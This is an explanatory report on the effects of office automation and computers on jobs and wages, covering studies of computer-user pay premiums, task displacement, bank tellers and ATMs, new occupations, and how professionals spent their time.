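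The slides also report a test of the score on individuals, using a 2008 survey in which 1,295 workers described their duties in their own words. People who used more specialized words earned more. But among people in the same occupation with similar education and experience, the difference in pay was small and barely distinguishable from chance. The score seems much better at distinguishing engineers from cashiers than one bookkeeper from another.

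Newer evidence supports the model's prediction about pay but not its prediction about jobs. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that only automation that lowers the expertise a job requires predicts stagnant wages and job loss. The model predicts more jobs in that case. The study covers AI, whose effects over a few years may differ from those of computers over four decades, but it is a reason to trust the model's pay prediction more than its employment prediction.

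### What it means for the people who did the routine tasks

For accounting clerks, the routine part of the job was mostly the tedious, unskilled part, and the clerks of 2018 had better-paid work than those of 1980. For inventory clerks, the routine tasks were the skilled ones. Computers took over the pricing and record-keeping and left people to count and stock the goods. When promoters of office automation said that workers would share in the gain, they assumed that routine work was tedious and unskilled.

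Even the accounting clerks' raise does not show that the people who lost routine tasks gained from it. A clerk who was 25 in 1980 was 63 in 2018, so most people in the later figures were not in the earlier ones. Some of the original clerks may have stayed and taken on the harder work, and others may have left because they could not do it. *AI and jobs* notes that models of this kind compare the economy before and after a change and ignore the transition, when workers lose jobs or retrain.

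The decline in accounting clerks was at least slow, averaging about 1 percent a year. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that firms can manage such a decline by not replacing people who leave. Cabot's exceptions department shrank this way. A slow national decline can still include sudden dismissals at particular firms, and it leaves fewer openings for people who would once have started out posting entries.

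Where the remaining work needed less expertise, newcomers received some of the gains. A person who could not have priced stock in 1980 could get a job as an inventory clerk in 2018, and its wage of $12.43 an hour may have been more than she could earn elsewhere. People who had already learned to price stock and keep the records lost, because employers no longer needed to pay for those skills.

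## Pay of computer users and of workers whose tasks were automated

In 1989, American workers who used a computer on the job earned 38 percent more per hour than those who did not. Part of the gap arose because the users were also better educated. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15 percent. If he was right, workers who learned to use computers shared in the gains from them, as promoters had promised.

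Krueger used the Current Population Survey, a government household survey that asked people in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer directly at work. The share who did rose from 25 to 37 percent. He had pay data for about 13,000 workers in each year. The table, with figures from the working-paper version of his study (1991), shows how the computer premium, the extra pay of computer users, shrank as he compared more similar people.

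| What the comparison holds constant | Premium in 1984 | Premium in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal details | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| The same details, plus 8 broad occupations | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| The same details, plus 44 narrower occupations | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| The same details, plus 44 occupations and 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

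The premium kept shrinking as Krueger added details about workers, and he saw that details he did not have, such as their ability, might reduce it further, so he tried several checks. People who used a computer only at home earned about 7 percent more than those who used none, compared with 18 percent for people who used one only at work. If computer use were just a sign of ability, the two premiums should have been about the same. In a separate survey of young workers who had stopped at high school, computer users earned about 11 percent more, and taking account of their grades and test scores barely changed that.

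Krueger also compared secretaries who used computers with those who didn't. The share who used them rose from 46 percent in 1984 to 77 percent in 1989, and users earned 6 percent more than non-users in 1984 and 9 percent more in 1989. The estimate for bookkeepers was also about 9 percent, but the sample was too small to rule out zero. Krueger then telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. The 83 that responded put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without them.

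Krueger then estimated how much computers had contributed to the growing value of education. Between 1984 and 1989, the extra pay associated with a year of schooling rose by about 1 percentage point, from 7.6 to 8.6 percent. Among people with the same computer use, it rose by only 0.6 points, so computer use accounted for a little over a third of the increase. When Krueger allowed the pay premium for computer use to be larger for better-educated people, that share rose to about half.

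### Pencils and chairs

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, made similar comparisons with three large surveys of German workers. They found a pay premium for computer use close to the American one. They also found large premiums for people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils at work, and for people who worked sitting down.

Employers do not pay extra for the ability to use a pencil, because nearly every adult has it. The pencil premium must come from other differences in workers or their jobs that the surveys did not record. Computer users tend to hold the same kinds of jobs as people who write at work, so the same differences could produce a computer premium even if computers did not raise pay. Krueger's own results hinted at this, since electronic mail carried the highest premium of any computer use, which he attributed to its popularity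 with high-ranking executives.

Employers may still have paid for computer skills, which, unlike pencil skills, were scarce in the 1980s. The German comparison cannot show how much of the premium, if any, came from those skills.

The premium also looks too large for the skill. In Krueger's 1989 data, it equaled the pay gain from about two and a half years of schooling, before he adjusted for occupation. In his telephone survey, most of the agencies trained secretaries before placing them, and nearly all of those paid for the training themselves, even though the secretaries could then leave. Krueger took this as evidence that computer skills were valuable, but it also suggests that they were cheap to teach. If so, more people should have learned them and the premium should have fallen.

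Research on the pay of computer users "effectively came to a halt" after the pencil finding, according to *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007). The finding mattered because Krueger's study was virtually the only direct evidence that computers had altered the wage structure, according to *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute paper.

### The same workers before and after

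A better test is to follow the same people and see whether their pay rises when they start using a computer. In *Does Unmeasured Ability Explain the Higher Wages of New Technology Workers*, Entorf and Kramarz (1997) used French data linking workers to their firms to examine whether computer users were more able or whether the technology made them more productive.

*New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) tracked the pay of the same French workers over time. Computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, much as in the United States, but they had already earned more before they got computers. Using a computer itself raised their pay by about 2 percent.

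Errors in the records could make this estimate too low. If a survey wrongly lists someone as a new user, her pay won't reflect any effect of starting to use a computer, which pulls the average toward zero. In the working-paper version, Entorf and colleagues allowed for such errors and concluded that the gain could not exceed 4 percent. They also found that computer users were less likely to lose their jobs, unless bad business conditions lasted too long.

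A before-and-after comparison can still miss gains that take years to appear. *Who gains from computer use?*, by Zoghi and Pabilonia, found a pay premium of 16.9 percent for Canadian computer users in a simple comparison. Workers who had just started using a computer gained little, while those who continued to use one gained much more. Learning to use a computer may take time to raise pay, or the workers who did well with computers may have been the ones who kept using them.

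Most of computer users' pay premium seems to reflect employers giving computers to people they already paid well. If computer use raised pay as little in the United States as in France, Krueger's calculation greatly overstates how much it contributed to the growing value of education.

However, computers could still have had a large effect on wages even if the premium for users was small. In the task model of Autor, Levy and Murnane, cheap computing lowers pay for routine work, even for a filing clerk who doesn't use a computer. It can also raise the pay of a manager who leaves the computer to his staff. Comparing users with non-users misses both effects. Krueger acknowledged that he had left out such spillovers, including the effect of a secretary's computer on her boss.

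### Automation and the wage structure

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the United States. They compared the groups by how many of their tasks machines had taken over, whether or not the workers used the machines. They attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the groups' relative pay since 1980 to the displacement of workers from routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

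They did not observe the displaced tasks directly. They inferred them from each industry's labor share, the part of its income that goes to workers. When a machine takes over a task, the money that used to pay for the work goes to the machine's owner, so the labor share falls. They assumed that this loss falls on workers in routine jobs:

task displacement of a group = the sum, over all industries, of (share of the group's pay that comes from the industry × the group's reliance on routine jobs there, relative to the industry average × percentage fall in the industry's labor share)

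Suppose insurers used to pay workers 60 cents of every dollar of income and now pay 54, a fall of 10 percent. One group earns 40 percent of its pay in insurance, and within insurance it relies on routine jobs twice as much as the average. If no other industry automated, the group's task displacement is 0.4 × 2 × 10 percent, or 8 percent. A second group also earns 40 percent of its pay in insurance but relies on routine jobs there half as much as the average, so its task displacement is 2 percent. The model predicts that the first group's pay will fall relative to the second's.

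An industry's labor share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as when a few companies come to dominate the industry and raise prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used a second version of the measure, which counts only the part of the fall that they could link to robots, specialized machinery and software. They also found that the relationship between displacement and pay held after they accounted for market power and the decline of unions. These results make automation a credible explanation for the changes in pay, but the estimate of how much it explains depends on how well changes in the labor share measure displacement by machines.

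The 50 to 70 percent figure combines the effects of office and factory automation. The formula treats a clerk whose work moves to billing software the same way as a welder whose work moves to a robot. Factories may well have mattered more than offices, at least for men, as the job-advertisement research by Atalay and colleagues suggested.

### Pay of the job and pay of the people in it

The research on groups also can't show what happened to the people whose tasks the machines took over. Women in their thirties with high school diplomas, for example, were entirely different people in 1980 and 2016. Figures for occupations have a similar problem. The pay of accounting and inventory clerks in 1980 and 2018 shows how pay changed in those two jobs, but doesn't follow the people who held them in 1980. Cabot Bank's pay figures for exceptions clerks include graduates hired during the period the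 figures cover.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer employs 100 claims clerks, each earning $40,000 a year. It installs software that makes clerks more productive, and it expands the department to 120. Ninety of the original clerks stay, but they are slow with the software, and their pay falls to $39,000. Ten leave for jobs that pay $30,000. Thirty newcomers who already know the software earn $43,000, up from $38,000 in their previous jobs.

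| Whose pay | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who holds the job at the time | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| The 100 original clerks, wherever they now work | $40,000 | $38,100 |
| The 30 newcomers | $38,000 | $43,000 |

The original clerks lost almost 5 percent of their pay, while the newcomers gained 13 percent. Data on the occupation as a whole would show only steady pay and a one-fifth rise in employment.

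Average pay in an occupation can rise even when every worker loses. Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks, half earning $30,000 and half earning $50,000. It dismisses 20 of the lower-paid clerks and cuts everyone else's pay by 2 percent. Average pay for the firm's clerks rises from $40,000 to $41,650.

### Patents matched to individual earnings

*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) tracked the original workers' earnings even after they changed employer or occupation. It linked workers' answers to the Current Population Survey, which record their occupation, with their Social Security earnings records, producing about 2.8 million yearly observations between 1981 and 2016. Because the records cover annual earnings, time out of work shows up as lost earnings.

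To measure which workers new technology affected, and when, they compared the text of patents with descriptions of tasks:

1. They had the language model GPT-4 classify the tasks in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* as routine or non-routine. It classified about 62 percent as routine.
2. They selected breakthrough patents, the top 10 percent on a score that rewards patents for being unlike earlier ones and similar to later ones.
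3. They scored how closely each patent's text resembled the routine tasks of each occupation, and separately its non-routine tasks. They set the lowest 80 percent of scores to zero.
4. For each occupation, industry and year, they combined the scores of the patents that firms in that industry had obtained.

The last step gives a worker's exposure to technology that resembles her routine tasks:

exposure = routine share of the occupation's tasks × log(1 + sum of the patents' similarity scores)

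The formula for non-routine tasks is the same, except that it uses the non-routine share instead of the routine share. This measure also depends on which technologies arrived, unlike exposure as the term has been used so far.

Kogan and colleagues assumed that technology resembling routine tasks saves labor, while technology resembling non-routine tasks makes workers more productive. For example, a patent for processing medical savings account transactions most closely matched the routine tasks of insurance claims clerks, and a patent for estimating construction costs matched the non-routine tasks of architects. Office workers were among the white-collar workers most exposed to labor-saving technology.

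They first used census data to examine pay and employment in each combination of occupation and industry. The table shows the estimated effect, over a decade, of moving from the median level of exposure to the 90th percentile.

| Outcome for the occupation in that industry | Technology that resembles routine tasks | Technology that resembles non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay of all workers | −4.6% | +9.1% |
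| Employment | −2.7% to −3.9% | Rose, and explains nearly all of the increase in total pay |
| Average earnings | −0.7% to −1.7% | No clear change |

The individual records show more harm to pay than these averages do, both from automation and from complementary technology. The averages show little harm from automation and none from complementary technology.

When technology replaced their routine tasks, people already in the job lost significantly more pay than the change in average earnings implied. White-collar and blue-collar workers both lost, as did workers with and without degrees. Age made almost no difference, nor did earning more or less than colleagues in the same job. More than half of the average loss came from an increase in what Kogan and colleagues call job destruction, in which a person changes employer and earns much less. Much of the loss therefore fell on people who had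 probably lost their jobs involuntarily.

When complementary technology gave workers better tools for skilled tasks, newcomers to the occupation earned more, but people already in it earned less. This was surprising because the economists' model had led them to expect higher pay for people who do those tasks. The losses were smaller than those from labor-saving technology. They were greatest among older workers and those who had earned more than colleagues in the same job, and were found mainly in white-collar work.

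Kogan and colleagues attribute this to some skills being specific to one generation of technology. An architect who has estimated costs by hand for 20 years earns more than her colleagues partly because she is good at it. Once software can produce the estimates, a recent graduate who knows the software may do it just as well. Kogan and colleagues note in their slides that a technology can complement an occupation and still displace the workers who lack the skills it requires.

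When the technology replaced routine tasks, the best-paid workers did not lose more than others. This suggests that their larger losses in the other case were not simply due to having further to fall. The difference between the two cases supports the explanation based on outdated skills, though it can't rule out others.

These losses are measured against the earnings of similar people in less exposed jobs, so they could reflect smaller raises instead of pay cuts. Firms might also have developed labor-saving technology where workers were already in trouble or hard to find. To check whether this affected their results, Kogan and colleagues predicted new patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, and got similar results.

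The study may miss much office automation because it assigns each patent to the industry of the firm that obtained it and has no direct data on who adopted the technology. Much office software came from computer companies, and a bank that bought it would not appear more exposed because of those companies' patents. The results may also not apply outside the United States. Kogan and colleagues cite European research on robots that found the reverse pattern, with gains for existing workers and losses for new entrants.

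Promoters had hoped that computers would make professionals better at their skilled work. In this American evidence, that kind of technology raised employment and newcomers' pay, but not the pay of the experienced professionals it was supposed to help. Once Kogan and colleagues separated out the direct effect on each worker's tasks, they found that innovation in an industry raised productivity and its workers' earnings in general. Among existing staff, the clearest beneficiaries were therefore workers whose own tasks the new technology did not affect.

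## How cheaper work led to more work and to new occupations

When software halves the time a piece of office work takes, an employer can get the same work from half the staff or twice as much from its current staff. Forecasters in the 1980s disagreed about which would happen to typing, because extra drafts could offset the labor saved on each page. Either outcome is possible in any partly automated occupation, and most automation is partial. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) reports that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010.

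### When automation adds jobs

The amount of work in an occupation is a simple product:

hours of work = units of output × hours per unit

Automation reduces the hours needed per unit, so total hours rise only if output grows enough to more than offset the saving. The percentage growth in output must be larger than the percentage saving in labor. If each unit takes 35 percent less labor, output must rise by 54 percent to keep everyone employed, because 1 / 0.65 is 1.54. A 50 percent saving requires output to double, and an 80 percent saving requires five times the output.

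Whether customers buy that much more depends partly on how strongly they respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 for a report that takes two hours. Labor accounts for $60 of the price and other costs for $40. Software cuts the time to one hour, and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, so the price drops to $70.

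If the reports are sales forecasts for small shops, many shops that couldn't afford one at $100 may buy one at $70. Sales rise from 1,000 to 2,500 a year, and the hours of work rise from 2,000 to 2,500. If the reports are annual accounts that the law requires, each company needs one set whatever the price. Sales rise only to 1,050, because a few customers switch from rival firms, and the hours of work fall from 2,000 to 1,050.

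Sales had to double to keep hours steady, but the price fell just 30 percent because labor was only part of the cost. Customers therefore had to buy about 2 percent more for every 1 percent off the price.

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) describes how power looms removed 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew because output rose more than fiftyfold. Weaving jobs increased until the 1920s, when people had most of the cloth they wanted. As the technology continued to improve, employment held steady and later declined.

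Telephone operators had no such period of growth. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching one city at a time, and the number of operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade, according to *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026). Once machines could connect calls by themselves, additional calls created hardly any work for operators.

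### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite bank tellers. ATMs first appeared in the United States in 1969. They took over tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits, at 27 cents per transaction compared with $1.07 for a teller. The number of ATMs grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002. Over the same period, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to the economics blog econlife (2015).

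Bessen gave two reasons why banks kept employing tellers after installing cash machines. First, the machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed, from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers opened more branches, raising the number in urban areas by 43 percent. Second, the tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable, because a teller who knew the customers could sell them loans and other services, which banks called "relationship banking".

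By Bessen's figures, the new branches did not quite make up for the smaller staffs. Each urban branch needed 35 percent fewer tellers, and there were 43 percent more branches, so urban teller jobs should have fallen by about 7 percent. Keeping the number of jobs level would have required 54 percent more branches. The national total did not fall, so something else must have helped, such as growth outside the cities.

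Besides cash machines, a wave of deregulation allowed banks to open more branches, as the economist David Autor noted in a remark quoted in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). If deregulation accounted for half of the growth in branches, cash machines alone would have cut urban teller jobs by about a fifth.

Oks also wrote that customers began banking by phone soon after Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. Brookings, a Washington think tank, credits the Check 21 Act, which Congress passed in 2003, with helping people deposit checks from their phones. As customers visited branches less, banks closed them. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent.

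The table shows two official counts of tellers. The count of all tellers comes from Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, including *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its May 2007 and May 2011 editions. The full-time count, which Oks used, comes from a household survey and is available as *Employed full time* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
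|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The number of tellers fell by 44 percent between 2007 and 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall another 13 percent by 2035.

Branch closures explain only part of the decline. Even if the number of branches fell by the full 30 percent, the remaining branches must have cut their tellers by about a fifth. Fewer visits per branch would explain some of that. The Bureau also expects newer cash machines and video kiosks to keep reducing the number of tellers each branch needs, so the phone was probably not the only cause.

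Still, Oks's distinction between the two technologies is useful. The cash machine reduced the labor in a branch visit, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The phone reduced the number of visits, and with it the demand for tellers' services. A study that ended in 2007 would not have included the phone's effect. As late as 2016, Bessen reported that teller employment had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000, though by then the number of full-time tellers had fallen by almost a third from its 2007 level.

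Relationship banking also did not turn the teller's job into highly skilled work. The Bureau still describes tellers as processing routine transactions and says they "may" recommend the bank's products. They need a high school diploma and short training. Their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

### Occupations that used computers

To find out whether tellers were typical, Bessen (2016) compared the growth of 317 American occupations between 1980 and 2013. He measured automation by the share of an occupation's workers who used a computer, which averaged 42 percent. The computer-use figures came from the government survey that Krueger had used to study pay.

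Occupations that used computers more grew faster. At the average level of use, computer use was associated with about 1.7 percent faster employment growth a year, a large difference given that the average occupation grew by 1.2 percent. Occupations with many routine tasks also grew faster when they used computers more.

But one occupation can grow by taking work from another. Before desktop publishing, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who set the type and sent it back for corrections. In the 1980s, software let designers set the type themselves. Employment rose among designers and fell among typesetters, so the growth in design jobs alone doesn't show the net effect on employment.

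Bessen therefore estimated a second equation, for each occupation within each industry:

employment growth = α × the occupation's computer use + β × computer use across the industry + other factors

Bessen found that occupations grow when their own workers use computers (a positive α) and shrink when others in the industry do (a negative β). The combined effect at average computer use was growth of only about 0.45 percent a year. The difference between this and the 1.7 percent doesn't exactly measure the jobs lost elsewhere, because the two estimates also come from differently organized data.

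The employment gains went mainly to well-paid occupations. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, 17 percent of workers used computers, and the combined effect reduced employment by 0.43 percent a year. In the highest-paid quarter, 70 percent used them, and employment grew. Administrative support and sales jobs tended to grow more slowly with computer use, though they also seemed more affected by offshoring.

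Bessen acknowledged that his analysis is "not strictly causal". Employers chose which workers got computers, and they gave them mostly to well-paid workers in occupations that may have been growing anyway. Bessen found that occupations that grew quickly in one decade were no more likely to use computers in the next. This is evidence against growth causing computer use, but a third factor, such as rising demand for professional services, could still have encouraged both.

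The estimates are also based on how much an occupation used computers, not on how much that use increased. When Bessen used the increase instead, he found no significant relationship with employment growth. He took this to mean that computer users benefit from a steady stream of better software. It could equally mean that computers, like the pencils in the German pay surveys, were more common in jobs that were doing well for other reasons.

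Bessen also adjusted both of his main figures to exclude job losses that he linked to how easily firms could move an occupation's work elsewhere. Without this adjustment, the 1.7 percent drops to 1.06 percent, and the combined effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Since computers and networks made it easier to send office work abroad, the adjustment may exclude some job losses that computers caused.

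Bessen cited two studies with stronger designs, one of a British tax incentive for small firms and one of the spread of broadband in Norway. He considered their results consistent with his own, in that jobs shifted from lower-paid to higher-paid office work. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that computers caused massive job losses before 2013, but not to show that they created jobs overall.

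Workers in growing occupations did not share the gains evenly. Computer use was associated with a widening pay gap between the best-paid and the typical worker in the same occupation. Bessen estimates that this accounts for about 45 percent of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the 90th percentile and the median across the whole workforce. Demand for graphic designers moved from print to websites and then to phones, and those who taught themselves the new skills did well. The median designer still worked mainly in print and had earned about the same for 30 years.

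### Spreadsheets and accountants

Accountants and file clerks both did routine arithmetic, but accountants' time cost more, so employers gained more by automating their arithmetic, mainly with spreadsheets. Bessen used this example to explain why computers spread fastest in well-paid occupations, even though clerks had more routine tasks.

Because a spreadsheet recalculated a whole budget at once, a manager could ask what would happen if sales fell by a tenth or interest rates rose by two percentage points, and expect an answer that afternoon. Accountants and analysts who had once prepared a single forecast could prepare several, and people could debate the assumptions.

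This could change a job without shortening it. A hypothetical analyst spends 6 hours on the arithmetic for each version of a budget and 2 hours choosing the assumptions and explaining the results, so the two versions her manager asks for take 16 hours. A spreadsheet then cuts the arithmetic to 15 minutes per version.

| | Versions | Arithmetic | Judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 12 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
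| Spreadsheet, same demand | 2 | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Spreadsheet, more demand | 7 | 1.75 hours | 14 hours | 15.75 hours |

If the manager asks for seven versions of the budget, the analyst is as busy as before and spends nearly all her time on skilled work, as the promoters of office automation predicted. If the manager still needs only two, budgets take less than a third of the analyst's time. The promoters' prediction is also right only if the seventh version deserves as much thought as the first. If it doesn't, the extra work is less skilled and less valuable than the table suggests.

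Employment figures can't show which of these happened. The official group that includes accountants grew by 91 percent between 1983 and 2002, but it also includes managers of every kind. The number of accounting clerks fell by about a third between 1980 and 2018. Both trends would be expected if accountants with spreadsheets took over clerks' work, as designers took over typesetting. They would also be expected if more companies and more complicated tax rules increased the demand for accountants while bookkeeping software replaced clerks.

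Some firms may also have given the title of accountant to people they would once have called bookkeepers. Testing the demand condition would require data on how many budgets and forecasts the same firms produced before and after they bought spreadsheets, and how many hours each one took, which occupational statistics don't include.

### New job titles since 1940

Whether automation adds jobs in existing occupations may matter less to the workforce as a whole if new kinds of work keep appearing. Every census asks Americans to write down their occupation, and the Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles to classify the answers. When enough people write a title that fits nothing in the index, the Bureau adds it. In 1900 Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant, and in 1910 as "Inventor, aeroplane". "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950,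 "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of this index and estimates that most Americans now work in job specialties that have appeared since 1940. The VoxEU column *The Geography and Determinants of 'New Work' in the United States* (2024) gives the estimate as 63 percent of employment in 2018.

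That figure is uncertain because public census data report only broad occupations, not individual titles. The researchers had to assume that employment was spread evenly across titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 percent of its workers as doing new work, even if hardly anyone held the new titles.

For their 2026 follow-up, MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, the same economists gained access to the job descriptions that people had actually written. They found that between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of workers held jobs introduced since 1970. This figure and the earlier 63 percent for jobs introduced since 1940 could both be right, but only if some 45 percent of today's workers hold jobs introduced between 1940 and 1970. It seems more likely that the 63 percent is too high.

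A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. People did nail care before 2000, but "Technician, fingernail" entered the index that year because the work had grown.

The kind of new work changed around the time computers reached most offices. From 1940 to 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since 1980 it has mostly been in well-paid professional occupations, and to a lesser extent in low-paid services. A clerk who lost her job in 1990 had fewer new clerical jobs to choose from than one who lost hers in 1960, and the new professional jobs usually required a degree.

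To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled an occupation's tasks, as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced, judging by the occupation's job titles, and as both if it resembled both. For example, they matched a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine to the tasks of mail handlers, and a patent for strengthening fingernails to the services of nail technicians.

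Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles and more jobs. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment fell in the occupations they affected. The analysis could separate these effects even though many occupations had many patents of both kinds. The pattern held when the economists used only the part of each patent flow that they could predict from breakthroughs two decades earlier. This makes it less likely that inventors were simply following growing occupations.

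These results seem to conflict with Bessen's finding that occupations grew faster when they used computers, probably because computer use includes both automation and augmentation. A spreadsheet removes arithmetic and also lets an analyst offer something new. Bessen's measure captures the combined effect, whereas the patent measure is meant to separate the two. The patent study also suggests that automation reduced demand for workers more strongly after 1980 than before, while the benefit from augmentation did not increase. The economists warned that their measures of innovation were too imprecise to be sure of this.

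New jobs paid well, but they went largely to people other than those whose work had been automated. In the follow-up, Autor and colleagues found that people in new jobs earned more than similar workers in the same occupation and industry. They attributed this premium to scarce expertise, and it was smaller for older job titles because more people had learned the work. Workers in new jobs were also younger and better educated than others, even within the same detailed occupation and industry. New occupations can therefore keep total employment up without much helping a 50-year-old clerk whose tasks have been automated.

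## Whether professionals were freed from routine work

Promoters of office automation predicted that managers and professionals would spend the time they saved on skilled work. Figures on jobs and pay can't show whether they did, because a banker can keep her title, get a raise, and still spend more of her week typing than before.

Peter Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, measured what people in offices did. He and Perry Schwartz had forecast that office systems would shift managers' and professionals' time toward skilled work.

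### Sassone's twenty departments

In 1985 Sassone began a series of 20 case studies in departments of five large American corporations to find out what their new computer systems were worth. His data turned out to be more useful for showing who did which work. He published the results in 1992, and the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the main ones in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*.

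Sassone (1988), in *Cost Benefit Analysis of Information Systems*, had already pointed out that the usual way of valuing an office system ignores what people do with the time it saves. A consultant would estimate that a system saved 10 percent of the time of 100 workers who each cost $50,000 a year, and value it at $500,000. But the workers might spend that time on their most important work or on chatting.

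His alternative was to record how people at each level of the organization divided their time between kinds of work. He gave this illustration, which is not a measurement of any real office:

| | Managerial work | Professional work | Clerical work | Non-productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Professionals | none | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Secretaries | none | none | 80% | 20% |

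In a 40-hour week, the professional in this table does 28 hours of professional work and 8 hours of clerical work. Suppose software halves the clerical work. If she spends the 4 saved hours on professional work, as the promoters expected, her professional work rises to 32 hours. If she spends them improving the fonts on her charts, it stays at 28. If her employer dismisses the secretary who did another 8 hours of typing for her, and she takes over that typing, her professional work falls to 24 hours.

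Sassone found that managers and professionals in the 20 departments spent a large part of their time on work that lower-paid employees could have done. Senior marketing staff in one corporation spent more than a day a week preparing charts and graphs for presentations. Corporate bankers at a large commercial bank spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

In a column that appears in Isegoria's *Administrative assistants did not do management, but managers did do administration* (2021), the economist Tim Harford describes the law of diminishing specialization, under which more senior people were more likely to do a bit of everything. Administrative work moved only from lower-paid people to higher-paid people.

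Sassone then compared a typical department with one whose staff were reasonably specialized. He estimated that the typical office could produce the same output with more support staff and fewer managers and professionals, saving more than 15 percent of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year. These figures imply an average cost of at most about $49,000 per employee, which is plausible for a corporate office at the time.

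### Why dismissing secretaries can cost money

A hypothetical department shows how the saving works. It needs 320 hours of professional work and 280 hours of support work a week. It employs ten professionals at $60,000 a year each and five secretaries at $25,000, all working 40 hours a week. The secretaries do 200 hours of the support work, and the professionals do the other 80.

New software cuts the support work by about 14 percent, to 240 hours. The manager dismisses three secretaries, which takes $75,000 off the payroll. The remaining two secretaries can do only 80 hours of support work, so the professionals have to do 160, twice as much as before. Their professional work falls from 320 hours a week to 240. To get it back to 320, the department has to hire two more professionals for $120,000.

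| Staffing that yields 320 hours of professional work | Support work done by professionals | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software: 10 professionals, 5 secretaries | 80 hours a week | $725,000 |
| With the software: 12 professionals, 2 secretaries | 160 hours a week | $770,000 |
| With the software: 9 professionals, 5 secretaries | 40 hours a week | $665,000 |
| With the software: 8 professionals, 6 secretaries | none | $630,000 |

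The department can therefore pay $45,000 more with the software than without it, even though the software saves labor. A manager might never hire the two extra professionals. The payroll would then be $650,000, which looks like a success, and the accounts would not show the 80 missing hours of professional work. That may be why firms tolerated the imbalance.

Under the cheapest staffing in the table, two of the original ten professionals lose their jobs. The eight who remain do only professional work, and they have idle time only if the calculation leaves out meetings. Sassone's remedy would have relieved professionals of routine work partly by employing fewer of them.

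Secretaries spend some of their time waiting for work. In Sassone's illustration, they are unproductive for 20 percent of the week, compared with 10 percent for professionals. Allowing for that, and assuming a 2,000-hour year, an hour of support work costs about $16 when a secretary does it and $33 when a professional does. The calculation also assumes that the department has enough work to fill a secretary's day and that handing over a task adds no cost.

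It is hard to know how far to trust the 15 percent figure, because five corporations that let an economist study their offices are not a random sample and the saving is a projection from a cost model. In the results that Newport quotes, Sassone did not report that any firm had actually saved that much by hiring more secretaries. The estimate is also in some tension with his earlier method, which inferred the value of each kind of work by assuming that firms already allocated labor efficiently. A firm that could save 15 percent of its payroll by restaffing was not allocating labor efficiently. The estimate must therefore depend on a simpler assumption, presumably that an office needs a given amount of each kind of work and should assign it to the lowest-paid people who can do it.

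The finding that professionals did a lot of support work is more reliable, because it depends only on a record of how they spent their time.

### Whether computers caused the imbalance

Newport reports that Sassone identified several causes and that office computers were a major one. Computers let managers and professionals do administrative tasks that had needed dedicated staff, and companies then employed fewer support staff.

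Harford's column gives a reason why this would happen. Adam Smith thought the division of labor raised output partly because specialists used specialized equipment. Most office workers now use the same equipment, a computer that can do the accounts, book a flight or edit a video. When only typists had word processors, a marketing manager had to give them his typing. Once he had his own computer, he could spend an afternoon making slides himself, even if he made them badly.

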